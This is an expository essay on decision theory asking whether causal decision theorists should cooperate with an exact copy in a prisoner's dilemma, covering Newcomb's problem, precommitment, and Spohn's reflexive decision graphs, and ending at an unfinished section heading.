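# Arguments that causal decision theorists should cooperate with an exact copy

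## The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, and why causal decision theory defects

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. The usual method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, add up the products, and prefer the act with the highest total. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act whose expected effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act given which she expects the best outcome, whether or not the act causes it. The two theories rarely recommend different acts in ordinary life, where an act mostly goes together with the things it causes. They can disagree when an act is a sign of something good that it does not cause.

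In a prisoner's dilemma, two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. If the other player is an exact copy of the agent, the two will choose alike, so it seems she need only ask whether she prefers that both cooperate or both defect. But a causalist (someone who accepts causal decision theory) apparently has to defect, because nothing she does affects her copy. Many causalists accept that conclusion. A minority of authors reply that a causalist who understands her situation will cooperate, though their reasons differ considerably.

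### The donation game

Suppose the agent is a deterministic computer program, so its internal state and inputs determine what it does. Someone makes an exact copy of it in the same state, moves the copy far away, and gives both programs identical inputs. Each must then either send the other $1,000,000 (cooperate) or take $1,000 for itself (defect). They are so far apart that even light could not travel between them before both have chosen.

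| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, copy $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, copy $0 | $1,000 each |

The payoffs of this donation game match those in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979). Lewis allowed the two prisoners to resemble each other to any degree and credited the special case of twins to Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Exact copies are guaranteed to make the same choice if they are deterministic and receive identical inputs. If one copy saw a light announcing that the other had already chosen, their inputs would differ and so might their choices.

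Both copies are also indexically selfish, meaning each cares only about what happens to itself, whichever copy it turns out to be. Without that condition the puzzle mostly disappears, because cooperating costs the agent $1,000 and gives the other $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist who valued the other's dollar at more than a tenth of a cent of her own would cooperate for ordinary causal reasons, even if the other agent weren't a copy. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses the same payoffs and the same threshold for two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Alice may wish Sue well and still have reason to defect, as long as she wants her own extra $1,000 more than she wants Sue to have the million.

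### The two sums

Let A be an act, and let K range over the ways things might stand that the act cannot influence. P is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, and u is the value of an outcome, here in dollars. The two theories then rank acts by these totals:

CDT: U(A) = sum over K of P(K) × u(A and K)

EDT: V(A) = sum over K of P(K given A) × u(A and K)

The first formula is Lewis's, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, and other causalists have written it differently. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states the contrast in statistical terms. EDT uses the average payoff among agents who actually perform the act, while CDT uses the average payoff that would result if an outside intervention made agents perform it. Intervening on the agent's act does not change the distant copy's act.

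In the donation game K has just two values, since the copy either cooperates or defects. Take a causalist who is 1% confident that her copy will cooperate:

U(cooperate) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

U(defect) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If she is 99% confident instead, the totals are $990,000 and $991,000. In general, with credence p that the copy cooperates, cooperation is worth p × $1,000,000 and defection is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so defection is worth $1,000 more at every p. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, get the same pattern with smaller payoffs, 2p for cooperation and 2p + 1 for defection. The agent therefore doesn't need to know p to decide. She may well decide to defect, infer that her copy has done the same, and lower p to almost zero, but cooperation is then worth roughly $0 and defection roughly $1,000,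 so she still defects. Her choice is stable, unlike in some other decision problems, where causalists change their minds each time they update on their own inclinations.

For EDT the relevant probabilities depend on the act. Given that the agent cooperates, the copy certainly cooperates, and given that she defects, it certainly defects:

V(cooperate) = 1 × $1,000,000 + 0 × $0 = $1,000,000

V(defect) = 0 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,000

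Cooperation's evidential value is $999,000 higher. The disagreement also arises without an exact copy. Lewis calculated that if the two players make the same choice with probability r, cooperation has the higher evidential value whenever r exceeds 0.5005, so the partner's choice need only be a slightly better guide to one's own than a coin toss.

### Dominance, and outcomes that cannot occur

The causalist can also argue without any probabilities. If the copy cooperates, the agent gets $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating. If the copy defects, she gets $1,000 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. She is better off defecting either way, so she should defect. Decision theorists say that defection *dominates* cooperation.

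As it stands, this form of argument also supports choices that are clearly wrong. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, adapt an example in which an extortionist threatens to smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether the windshield ends up broken or intact, she would rather have kept the $10. Yet she should obviously pay, because paying prevents the damage and a new windshield costs $1,000. Causalists therefore limit the principle to states that the agent knows she cannot influence. The copy's choice is such a state, provided that "influence" means ordinary causal influence by her act.

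Critics object that two of the four boxes in the table describe impossible events. Soares and Fallenstein point out that identical deterministic agents cannot choose differently, and that CDT ignores this connection because it is logical rather than causal. At p = 1%, the causalist values cooperation at $10,000 because she gives 99% weight to cooperating alone, which she knows will never happen. If she cooperates, she will get a million dollars. Her figure for cooperation is accurate only when p is 1, and her figure for defection only when p is 0, so at least one of them is wrong whatever p is.

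*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) compares the causalist to someone who imagines a working calculator giving 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while holding fixed that the sum is 7336. It concludes that dominance gives CDT no independent support, because every way of imagining alternatives has its own dominance principle and the causalist has used the one that fits hers. Leslie (1991) coined the term "quasi-causes" for the relation that CDT leaves out. In his example, someone with a perfect double in the other half of the universe quasi-causes whatever the double does, and can get a stone thrown there by throwing one here.

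The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the causalist Howard Sobel's view that defecting is rational even when an agent is certain her partner will choose as she does. An agent who cooperates is sure to receive her million, but she would have had $1,001,000 had she defected. On this view, cooperation is "auspicious but not efficacious". Lewis also held that defecting is rational, however alike the partners are and however certain they are of deciding alike.

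The charge of impossibility also applies to one of the two *matching* outcomes, because a deterministic agent's state and program are compatible with only one of her two acts. To deliberate, she has to imagine her computation ending in a way that it will not. The causalist imagines her own output changing while the copy's stays fixed, whereas the critic imagines both changing together. Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of such suppositions. Academic philosophers dispute the related question of whether CDT can cope with determinism in general, which Adam Elga posed as a dilemma and Fusco tries to answer in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Impossibility alone therefore does not refute the causalist, but she still has to explain why she should hold her copy's act fixed when the process that produces it is the one she is now running.

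Another complaint against defecting is that copies who cooperate end up rich and copies who defect do not. Neal considers a similar complaint about people who are alike but not exact copies. If embezzlers from one population meet in random pairs, those who cooperate finish $1,000 worse off on average than those who defect. Cooperators can come out ahead only if the population divides into groups with different rates of cooperation and people meet partners from their own group. A pair of exact copies is the limiting case of such a group, where the cooperators' advantage is largest. Neal replies to the general case that nobody controls which group she belongs to, and he attributes any remaining discomfort to moral feelings about agents whom the problem stipulates to be psychopathic. That reply is less convincing for copies, because their "group" has no rate of cooperation apart from what this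 deliberation produces. A causalist may grant that she should have committed to cooperating before the copying, had she been able to, and still hold that she should defect now.

### Newcomb's problem

Several of the arguments for causalist cooperation were first made about a different puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick first published. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would one-box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would two-box.

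In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an evidential expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Causal decision theory (CDT) treats the contents of the boxes as already settled, and Spencer and Wells prove that the causal expected value of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher whatever the agent's credences. They defend two-boxing, but they think the standard dominance argument for it rests on a false principle. In one of their cases, a predictor seeks to frustrate the agent. She may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. The predictor has put the whole $100 in whichever box it expects her to leave, or split it evenly if it expects her to take the envelope. The causal expected values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and CDT never favors the envelope. Spencer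 and Wells say she should take it. The causalist formula is therefore disputed even among people who accept the causalist verdict on Newcomb's problem.

Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In both the dilemma and Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a sure thousand and may also receive a million through a process she cannot affect. The two differ only in the condition for the million. In Newcomb's problem, she gets it if she was predicted to leave the thousand, and in the prisoner's dilemma, she gets it if her partner leaves his. But a Newcomb problem does not require anyone to make a prediction, before the choice or at all. It requires only a process whose result could serve as a prediction. The best such process is to build a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of her predicament, and see what it does. A fellow prisoner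 is a replica of this sort, though usually a poor one.

Neal objects that ordinary prisoners do not predict each other individually, since Sue's choice is as good a guide to what any similar embezzler will do as to what Alice will do. This objection has little force when the players are exact copies. A difference in the payoffs matters more. A simulation inside a predictor might care about the money the real chooser will get, whereas each player in the donation game cares only about its own winnings. An argument that succeeds for Newcomb's problem may therefore fail for copies.

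### Three kinds of argument and four tests

The arguments for causalist cooperation fall into three families. One family relies on a common cause of both acts. If the agent's decision, as distinct from the movement that carries it out, causes her copy's act as well as her own, she may count the copy's cooperation among its effects. Wolfgang Spohn reasons this way about Newcomb's problem and concludes that causal expected value favors taking one box, a conclusion Spencer and Wells list as heterodox. Other authors give the same role to the procedure the copies share. Yudkowsky and Soares also have the agent choose that procedure's output, though they present the idea as a rival to CDT.

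Another family of arguments starts from self-locating belief, or belief about who, where or when one is. A copy that cannot tell which copy it is may have to count the effects of its act from both positions. The remaining family appeals to simulation. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, she may be the simulation, and her choice then helps to cause what goes into the box. Neal recommends that Alice and Sue defect and that agents two-box against any realistic predictor, but thinks CDT favors one-boxing in the simulation case.

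CDT would recommend cooperation if we simply added a rule that copies must cooperate. Four tests help distinguish a principled argument from that kind of repair.

Anyone arguing that causal decision theorists should cooperate with an exact copy should judge acts only by their effects. They may claim that an act or a decision has more effects than people had supposed, but they have to show that these really are effects. Counting the copy's cooperation merely because one's own makes it certain means adopting evidential decision theory.

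A new premise about causation or personal identity should also have support that doesn't depend on the verdict that one should cooperate. It should be plausible to someone who has never heard of the donation game. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often declare that a theory gets a case right without saying what would count as performing well.

The argument should cover indexically selfish copies because they make the case hard, a point made by critics of the appeal to identity uncertainty. Neal doubts that a simulated person could coherently care nothing for the real one. He argues that who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so a person indifferent to someone nearly identical would also be indifferent to their own future self. If he is right, the stipulation of selfishness is defective. But persuading the copies not to be selfish changes what they want and leaves open what selfish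 agents should do.

Finally, the argument should not imply that people ought to avoid a harmless act merely because it is a symptom of disease. In the standard example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares value the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and escaping death from cancer at $1,000,000. If smoking and the lesion always go together, and 99% of people with the lesion get cancer against 1% of those without it, a simple evidential calculation gives $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. A causal decision theorist smokes, because refraining would not remove the lesion. This test is hardest for arguments that appeal to a common cause, since the lesion is a common cause too. Anyone who makes one must explain why an agent may treat her copy's act, but not her cancer, as something she settles by choosing.

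The smoking lesion example has weaknesses. An agent who notices her craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence, so a careful evidentialist may smoke too. Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should abandon the problem because it is too contrived, since it requires people to choose without knowing their own desires. The example still works as a test if we stipulate that the agent cannot detect the lesion's influence before she acts.

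## Committing before the copy is made

Few causalists dispute that an agent can have good reason to commit herself to cooperating before anyone copies her. Suppose the agent is a program that someone will copy on Tuesday, and both programs will play the donation game on Wednesday. If she changes her own state on Monday so that she will cooperate on Wednesday, the copy will have that change too. Her act on Monday then causes both acts of cooperation in the ordinary sense, and CDT counts both among its effects. Neal makes the matching point about Newcomb's problem. The chooser must have time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because any earlier thinking might influence the prediction.

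### What a binding commitment is worth

Assume that on Monday the agent counts the original program's winnings as her own. If she does nothing, she expects both programs to defect on Wednesday. If she binds herself, both will cooperate:

U(bind) = $1,000,000 − the cost of binding

U(do nothing) = $1,000

She should therefore be willing to pay up to $999,000 to bind herself. The evidential values of cooperating and defecting in the game itself differ by the same amount, so a causalist acts on this difference on Monday but will disregard it when she plays on Wednesday. If she cared equally about both programs that will descend from her, binding herself would be worth $1,998,000.

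A commitment that might fail is still worth something. The two programs will either both keep it or both break it. If they keep it with probability q, making it is worth q × $999,000 more than doing nothing, so a commitment with a 50% chance of lasting is worth $499,500.

The commitment must also bind the copy. A contract signed on Monday could do this by fining each program $1,001 for defecting. Defecting then pays $1 less than cooperating whatever the other program does, so both cooperate for ordinary causal reasons and neither pays the fine. If the contract fined only the original, and each program knew which one it was, the original would cooperate, the copy would defect, and the original would get nothing.

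Resolving to cooperate may not be enough. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of binding. In the first, an agent has an extra act available that takes her straight to the outcome of a plan, as signing the contract does. In the second, she has the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. Willpower does not help a causalist here, because carrying out a plan to cooperate would violate CDT on Wednesday, and then she would not be a causalist after all. If she expects to remain one, she can foresee on Monday that she will defect.

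Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Gauthier (1994) discusses at length in *Assure and Threaten*, has the same structure. A donor who is very good at detecting intentions will give you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin in the morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day. By morning you will either have the money or not, so drinking will only make you ill. Kavka thought drinking could not be rational. Anyone who agrees, and who expects to act rationally, will struggle to form the intention that earns the million.

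### Once the copies exist

If Monday's arrangement left the agent no choice on Wednesday, decision theory does not apply to what she does that day. If she still had a choice, defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating, as before, because her copy has already inherited everything it will inherit. Orthodox causalists therefore distinguish whether a disposition is worth acquiring from whether it is rational to act on it.

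Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, defends this separation with an example from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber saw him take the drug and already knows what it does, so the burning achieves nothing. Parfit finds it hard to believe that burning the manuscripts is rational merely because it results from a useful state of mind.

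Elga's (2020) short play *Newcomb University* shows how odd the causalist position can look. Professor Causey keeps touching electrical outlets that scan people's brains and shock anyone predicted to touch them. Not touching such an outlet would have brought a worse shock. Of the replies Elga lists for causalists, the one that applies to copies is that somebody who expects to meet many of these outlets would benefit from becoming a person who leaves them alone. Causey may be irrational for not making that change, or for continuing to work in the building, but on this reply neither failing counts against CDT.

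One-boxers often taunt causalists by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) answers that two-boxers never had a choice about having a million, since there was no million for them to take. The riches were "reserved for the irrational". Lewis preferred to call irrationality "pre-rewarded", to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes the reward. The same reply applies to the donation game, where an agent whose copy defects can get only nothing or $1,000. But in that game the defector faces the worse pair of options because her copy reasoned exactly as she did, not because a predictor rewards irrationality, so it is harder for her to blame her poverty on bad luck.

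Lewis did not think he had refuted the one-boxers. He looked for a moral that both sides would have to accept, namely that a good enough predictor can always arrange for rational people to end up poor. To test it, he imagined a predictor who rewards whichever choice is irrational by evidentialist standards. No such predictor is possible, because once he convincingly announces which choice he will reward, EDT recommends that choice. Evidentialists can therefore consistently deny the moral, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

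Meacham complains that Lewis's reply shows only that causalists are consistent. He is more persuaded by cases where evidentialists do badly, such as one by Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A winning bet on the Yankees earns $1 and a losing one costs $2, while a winning bet on the Red Sox earns $2 and a losing one costs $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidentialist then always backs the Red Sox, since that bet pays more if she will win and costs less if she will lose. She can expect to lose $7 overall. A causalist ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* offers causalists a different answer, that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates in the long run, not how much she has.

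### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Gauthier rejects the separation between useful dispositions and rational acts. In his main example, a farmer's crops will ripen next week and his neighbor's a week later. Both would gain by harvesting together, but the neighbor will help only if he expects help in return. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so when his turn to help comes, he will have nothing to gain from the work. If he considers only the future effects of each act, he cannot sincerely promise to help, and he harvests alone.

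Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by their overall effect on how well a life goes, including the effect of the acts they make possible. An agent should honor a commitment if honoring it leaves her better off than she would have been had she made none. He would therefore drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. A commitment made on Monday to cooperate in the donation game passes the same test, because the agent gets $1,000,000 by cooperating and would have had $1,000 without the commitment. The test does not usually require people to carry out threats that have failed, since they would have been better off never making them. It also applies only to commitments the agent really made, so if she first hears of the game after the copying, she has nothing to honor and should judge her acts by their effects in the usual way.

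Parfit replies with the example of a castaway who has trained himself to ignore threats, a disposition that once saved his life. His companion, in a momentary lapse, now threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. Rescuers have just landed, so he would lose almost nothing by giving in. But the disposition has left him better off than he would have been without it, and Parfit argues that on Gauthier's view he should therefore refuse and die. Parfit says that being trustworthy benefits us while we negotiate agreements but need not benefit us when we keep them. Similarly, the agent's resolution seems to have helped her on Tuesday, when it passed to her copy, but need not help her when she acts on it.

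The farmer, unlike the copies, can break his promise after his neighbor has helped him. An agent who drops her resolution on Wednesday can be sure that her copy is dropping it too, so she will end up with $1,000 instead of $1,001,000. An evidentialist will conclude that she should keep her resolution, but a causalist will answer that breaking it is only a sign that her copy has broken its own.

Meacham asks what a theory should say to agents who had no means of binding themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne had argued that if a theory leads only such agents into disaster, we should blame the inability and not the theory. Meacham thinks this changes the subject. It is true that the agents would be all right in some other situation, but that doesn't make the theory's advice in this one any better. He describes an alternative, cohesive decision theory, which has an agent do whatever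 she would have bound herself to do, whether or not she ever had the chance. A strategy s assigns an act to every decision problem she might face. With P₀ for her initial credences, u₀ for her initial values and w for a way the world might be:

Value of s = sum over w of P₀(w, supposing she follows s) × u₀(w)

She finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present problem. If "supposing" is read causally, this is a causal version of the rule. Judged from before the copying, a strategy of cooperating with exact copies is worth $1,000,000 and one of defecting is worth $1,000. She therefore cooperates on Wednesday, even if she never thought about the problem on Monday.

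Meacham finds such rules more attractive than standard decision theory in several respects but does not finally endorse them. Under them, an alcoholic should go to a bar she enjoys, even if she expects to give in and drink once she arrives, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. It is also unclear which credences count as initial. Meacham prefers those an agent should have with no evidence to those she happened to start life with. The causal version has a further problem for a strict causalist, because it revises CDT. It judges strategies by their effects but recommends Wednesday's act because it belongs to the best strategy, even though defecting then has better effects.

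### A copy made yesterday and a copy made tomorrow

Timing also limits what commitment can do, even for agents who can bind themselves however they like. Meacham imagines a predictor who made its prediction before the chooser was born. Nothing the chooser does can influence that prediction, so a causalist would see no benefit in binding herself to take one box, and she ends up with $1,000.

The same limit appears when a CDT agent can rewrite its own decision rule. *Son of CDT*, an Arbital encyclopedia entry, describes the successor that a CDT agent would write if it expected the successor to face Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor, but both boxes if the predictor examined the original agent and inferred what the successor would do. This is because writing the new code helps cause the prediction only in the first case.

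Now suppose that it is Monday and the agent is wondering whether to rewrite herself as a cooperator. If her partner will be a copy made tomorrow, rewriting is worth $999,000, for the reasons already given. If her partner is a copy made yesterday, the copy already exists and is considering the same change. With credence p that it will end up cooperating, her options are worth:

U(rewrite) = p × $1,000,000

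U(leave the rule alone) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

This is the original dilemma one step earlier, when the agent chooses whether to change her rule. She leaves it alone, so does her copy, and each gets $1,000. The donation game as first described is such a case if nobody warned the agent about it before she was copied.

By causalist standards, the best rule for an agent who can rewrite her own program would be to cooperate with copies that descend from her rewritten state and defect against all others. A copy made yesterday, before the rewrite, would reason exactly as she does and adopt the same rule. The two programs would then be identical but defect against each other, while each would cooperate with a copy of itself made tomorrow. Causal history matters more than the date, so she would also defect against a copy built tomorrow from a recording taken yesterday.

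The distinction is hard to maintain if the agent won't know which kind of partner she has. Let r be the probability that the partner descends from her rewritten state. A rule of always cooperating then gains $999,000 with probability r and loses $1,000 otherwise, so it is worth adopting whenever r is above 0.1%. A causalist who rewrites herself under this uncertainty will therefore often cooperate even with copies made before she rewrote herself.

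The timing limit does keep the argument for commitment from wrongly ruling out smoking in the smoking lesion problem, since a resolution not to smoke cannot remove a lesion that is already there. Spohn would move the limit back by treating the decision as one the agent had in effect made all along. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion.

### Neal's verdict and exact copies

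In August 2026, Neal defended the orthodox view of the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that Alice and Sue should defect because neither embezzler controls what the other does. He also calculated that if Alice starts with a 50% credence that Sue will cooperate, EDT favors cooperating unless Alice already knows as much about embezzlers as she would from watching about a thousand of them, half of whom cooperated. With less knowledge than that, her own choice is strong enough evidence of Sue's for EDT to recommend cooperating.

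Neal's argument does not cover the case of an exact copy. He assumes that neither woman knows much about how the other decides, and Alice learns about Sue only by treating them both as members of one population. An agent facing an exact copy knows that the copy decides by the same process she does. Neal's point about control would still apply if control requires causal influence by the act itself. But those who argue that causalists should cooperate dispute either that requirement or the assumption that her act has no causal influence on what the copy does.

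He comes closest to exact copies when he discusses Newcomb's problem for AI systems. A predictor could duplicate a program, run the duplicate in the same artificial environment on a faster computer, and predict the original's choice perfectly. His argument for one-boxing when the chooser might be a simulation is about humans, and he says it is unclear whether an AI should choose the same way. He suggests that before we can even consider this question, we may have to settle whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

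## Spohn's reflexive decision graphs: the decision as a common cause

A commitment made before the copying works because it causes both acts. Wolfgang Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that an agent's decision can do the same, even if she never took any step to bind herself. Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976 and had accepted Lewis's reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, but that reply came to sound "self-pitying" to him. He now thinks causal decision theorists should take one box, and that they can do so without giving up any causalist principle if they include the agent's decision among the causes they consider.

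### Acts, occurrences and decisions

Spohn draws a decision problem as a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. An *action node* is something the agent does, such as taking one box or two. An *occurrence node* is anything else that happens that she controls at most indirectly, such as the prediction or the money she receives. A *decision node* is the state of mind in which she settles on an act, a complex of beliefs and desires ending in an intention. Spohn's argument depends on distinguishing the decision from the act, a distinction most writers lose by calling the act itself the decision or the choice.

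An ordinary decision graph contains only actions and occurrences. In the usual causalist graph of Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction each have an arrow to the money, but no arrow connects them to each other. The prediction is therefore equally probable whichever act the agent chooses, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. The same would hold if the prediction came after the act, as long as the act did not influence it.

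If we add an arrow from the act to the prediction, everybody would agree that the agent should take one box, just as they would if her choice could cause the box to have been filled. Spohn thinks backward causation is absurd and that the story excludes it, but he still defends the graph with the extra arrow because he thinks the arrow means something other than backward causation.

### Deciding to drink the toxin

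Spohn explains the idea with Kavka's toxin puzzle. In his version, a scientist offers the agent $10,000 if by midnight she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day, and a brain scanner called a cerebroscope checks her intention.

The ordinary graph has an arrow from drinking to how she feels and an arrow from the scanner's reading to the reward. Nothing connects drinking with the reading, so she should not drink. But this graph leaves out her intention. Spohn calls a graph that includes the intention *reflexive*.

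Where the intention belongs in the graph depends on when she decides. If she decides only at noon, in front of the glass, her decision affects only whether she drinks, and she should decide not to. But the scientist asked her to decide before midnight. An early decision affects both the scanner's reading and whether she drinks the next day. If she would pay $500 to avoid the illness, deciding to drink is worth $9,500 and deciding not to drink is worth nothing. So she decides to drink, and at noon she does so without reconsidering.

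Meacham would object that a causalist can't expect to carry out such a plan, because under CDT she should not drink once noon comes. Spohn answers that she makes no second decision at noon. He takes being decided to include intending to keep to the decision and refusing to reconsider it, and his definition of a reflexive graph allows each act only one decision as its direct cause. He grants that people sometimes decide twice. A woman may sincerely promise to marry a man and two weeks later sincerely resolve not to. But that is an observer's description; from her own point of view, an agent who expects to decide the same matter again later has not yet decided it.

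Spohn's argument needs decisions that come well before the acts they cause. These are common, since people go to bed with a plan for the morning and choose their vacations months ahead. The argument also needs decisions to have effects other than those acts, and Spohn says that the whole argument "stands and falls" with this. His evidence is that we read people's intentions from their faces and gestures as well as from what they do. Both premises are plausible to someone who has never heard of Newcomb's problem. It is less clear that a rational agent can refuse to reconsider when reconsidering would benefit it. By Spohn's definition, a decided agent won't reconsider, but the definition doesn't show that anyone can be decided in this sense. This would be easier for a computer program than for a person, since the program could store its choice and look it up before applying its usual decision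 rule.

### An earlier factor, or the decision itself

In Newcomb's problem, acts and predictions match, but neither causes the other. They must then have a common cause, according to Hans Reichenbach's principle. Ellery Eells, whose 1982 book Spohn discusses, took the common cause to be some unknown earlier factor that causes both the prediction and the agent's decision. The decision then causes her act, and because it is a complete cause of the act, the earlier factor can influence the act only through the decision.

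In a simple case of this kind, half of all choosers have a certain trait, and the predictor, who detects it perfectly, puts the million in the box for exactly those people. Of those with the trait, 99% decide to take one box, compared with 1% of those without it. A woman who notices that she has decided to take one box can be 99% confident that the million is there. She should remain 99% confident even if her hand then reaches for both boxes, because she learns nothing more about the trait from the movement than she already learned from her decision. For her, taking one box now has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $991,000. If she had noticed that she had decided to take both, the values would have been $10,000 and $11,000.

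Statisticians say that the decision *screens off* the act from the prediction. Eells concluded that an agent who knows her own mind should take both boxes, even if she is an evidentialist. Philosophers still dispute this "tickle" defense of EDT. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) notes arguments that such attempts to reconcile EDT with causal decision theory have failed. But Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that introspection can break the correlation if we model rational deliberation properly, and Khan builds on that model.

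Spohn makes one change to Eells's graph, which he calls "shamefully simple". He removes the mysterious earlier factor and lets the decision itself cause the prediction. That gives four graphs of Newcomb's problem, in all of which the act and the prediction together determine the money:

| Graph | What causes the prediction | What causes the act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual causalist graph | Nothing shown | Nothing shown | Both boxes |
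| Same graph with the extra arrow | An arrow from the act | Nothing shown | One box |
| Eells's reflexive graph | An earlier factor | The decision, which the earlier factor causes | Both boxes |
| Spohn's reflexive graph | The decision | The decision | One box |

Screening off occurs in Spohn's graph too. Once the agent knows that she has decided to take one box, reaching for both would tell her nothing new about the prediction. The two reflexive graphs give different advice only when we compare decisions instead of movements. In Eells's graph, a different decision would leave the earlier factor and the prediction as they were, so deciding to take both boxes is worth $1,000 more. In Spohn's graph, a different decision would change the prediction. If the predictor reads decisions correctly 99% of the time, the totals are:

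U(decide on one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

U(decide on both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An evidentialist gets the same figures, but in Spohn's account the probabilities measure the decision's effects. The agent can't do better by deciding on one box while planning to take both at the last moment. Such a plan is a decision to take both, and Spohn assumes that the predictor can tell a real commitment from an apparent one.

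### Three smokers

Spohn uses three stories about smoking to show that he has not simply adopted evidential decision theory. In the true story, smoking causes lung cancer, so people should not smoke. In another, the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, and someone with the desire should smoke. This story has the structure of Eells's graph.

In the remaining story, smoking is again harmless, but the desire to smoke causes cancer by a separate route. This story has the structure of Spohn's graph, and he says that a rational person in it won't smoke and won't even want to. Smoking is permissible only in the story about the gene, because neither the act nor the decision changes the risk of cancer there. Spohn therefore passes the hardest test for arguments from a common cause. He counts a correlation between an act and something else as a reason only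 if the agent's own decision causes both.

The case of the harmful desire is more doubtful than Spohn suggests, because people rarely choose their desires. Suppose, as before, that the pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000, and that the harmful state of mind raises the risk of cancer from 1% to 99%. If that state is an intention the agent can choose whether to form, forming it costs her an expected $979,000 on balance. If it is a craving she already has and can't get rid of, her risk is 99% whether or not she smokes, so she gains $1,000 by smoking. Spohn's verdict holds for states of mind that her deliberation controls. But his decision nodes include her beliefs and desires as well as her intention, so it isn't obvious that she controls everything in a node.

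### Where the backward arrow comes from

Spohn also has to explain how his reflexive graph justifies the ordinary graph with an arrow from the act to the prediction. He derives the ordinary graph by an operation he calls *truncated reduction*.

In the reflexive graph, the decision causes both the act and the prediction. The reduction deletes the decision node, but the act and the prediction are still correlated, so the reduced graph needs an arrow between them. Without one, it would wrongly imply that they are independent. An arrow in a reduced graph may stand for direct causation, as usual, but it may also stand for a causal chain with its middle link left out, or for a missing common cause. Spohn proves that these possibilities cover every case except a rare arrangement of four variables.

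The truncation then deletes every arrow that points to the act, because the agent sets the act herself. Spohn takes this step from Judea Pearl's work on causal models, though he had described a similar procedure in the 1970s. This is how causal decision theorists usually ignore correlations that an act does not cause.

Spohn changes the normal rule for reductions, under which arrows run from earlier events to later ones. That rule would make the new arrow run from the prediction to the act, and truncation would delete it, leaving the usual causalist graph, on which the rational choice is to take both boxes. Under Spohn's rule, when the missing common cause is the agent's present decision, the new arrow always starts at the act, even if the other effect happened first, so it survives truncation. He calls it a "shadow arrow", a trace of the deleted decision.

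Spohn defends the change on grounds of consistency. If the predictor scanned the agent's decision in advance but wrote down the prediction an hour after she acted, the new arrow would run from the act to the prediction, and even the normal rule would keep it. The causal structure is the same in both cases, so Spohn thinks the time of the prediction should not affect the advice.

A two-boxer could be equally consistent by deleting the arrow in both cases, so the shadow arrow is not an independent reason to take one box. Its support for one-boxing comes from the reflexive graph, where the decision influences the prediction by ordinary causation, so anyone who rejects that graph can also reject the arrow.

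The same operation leaves no connection between the act and the prediction in Eells's graph. Deleting the decision creates an arrow from the earlier factor to the act, but truncation then removes that arrow. So under this rule, not every correlation is a reason to act.

### Why acts have no probabilities at the point of choice

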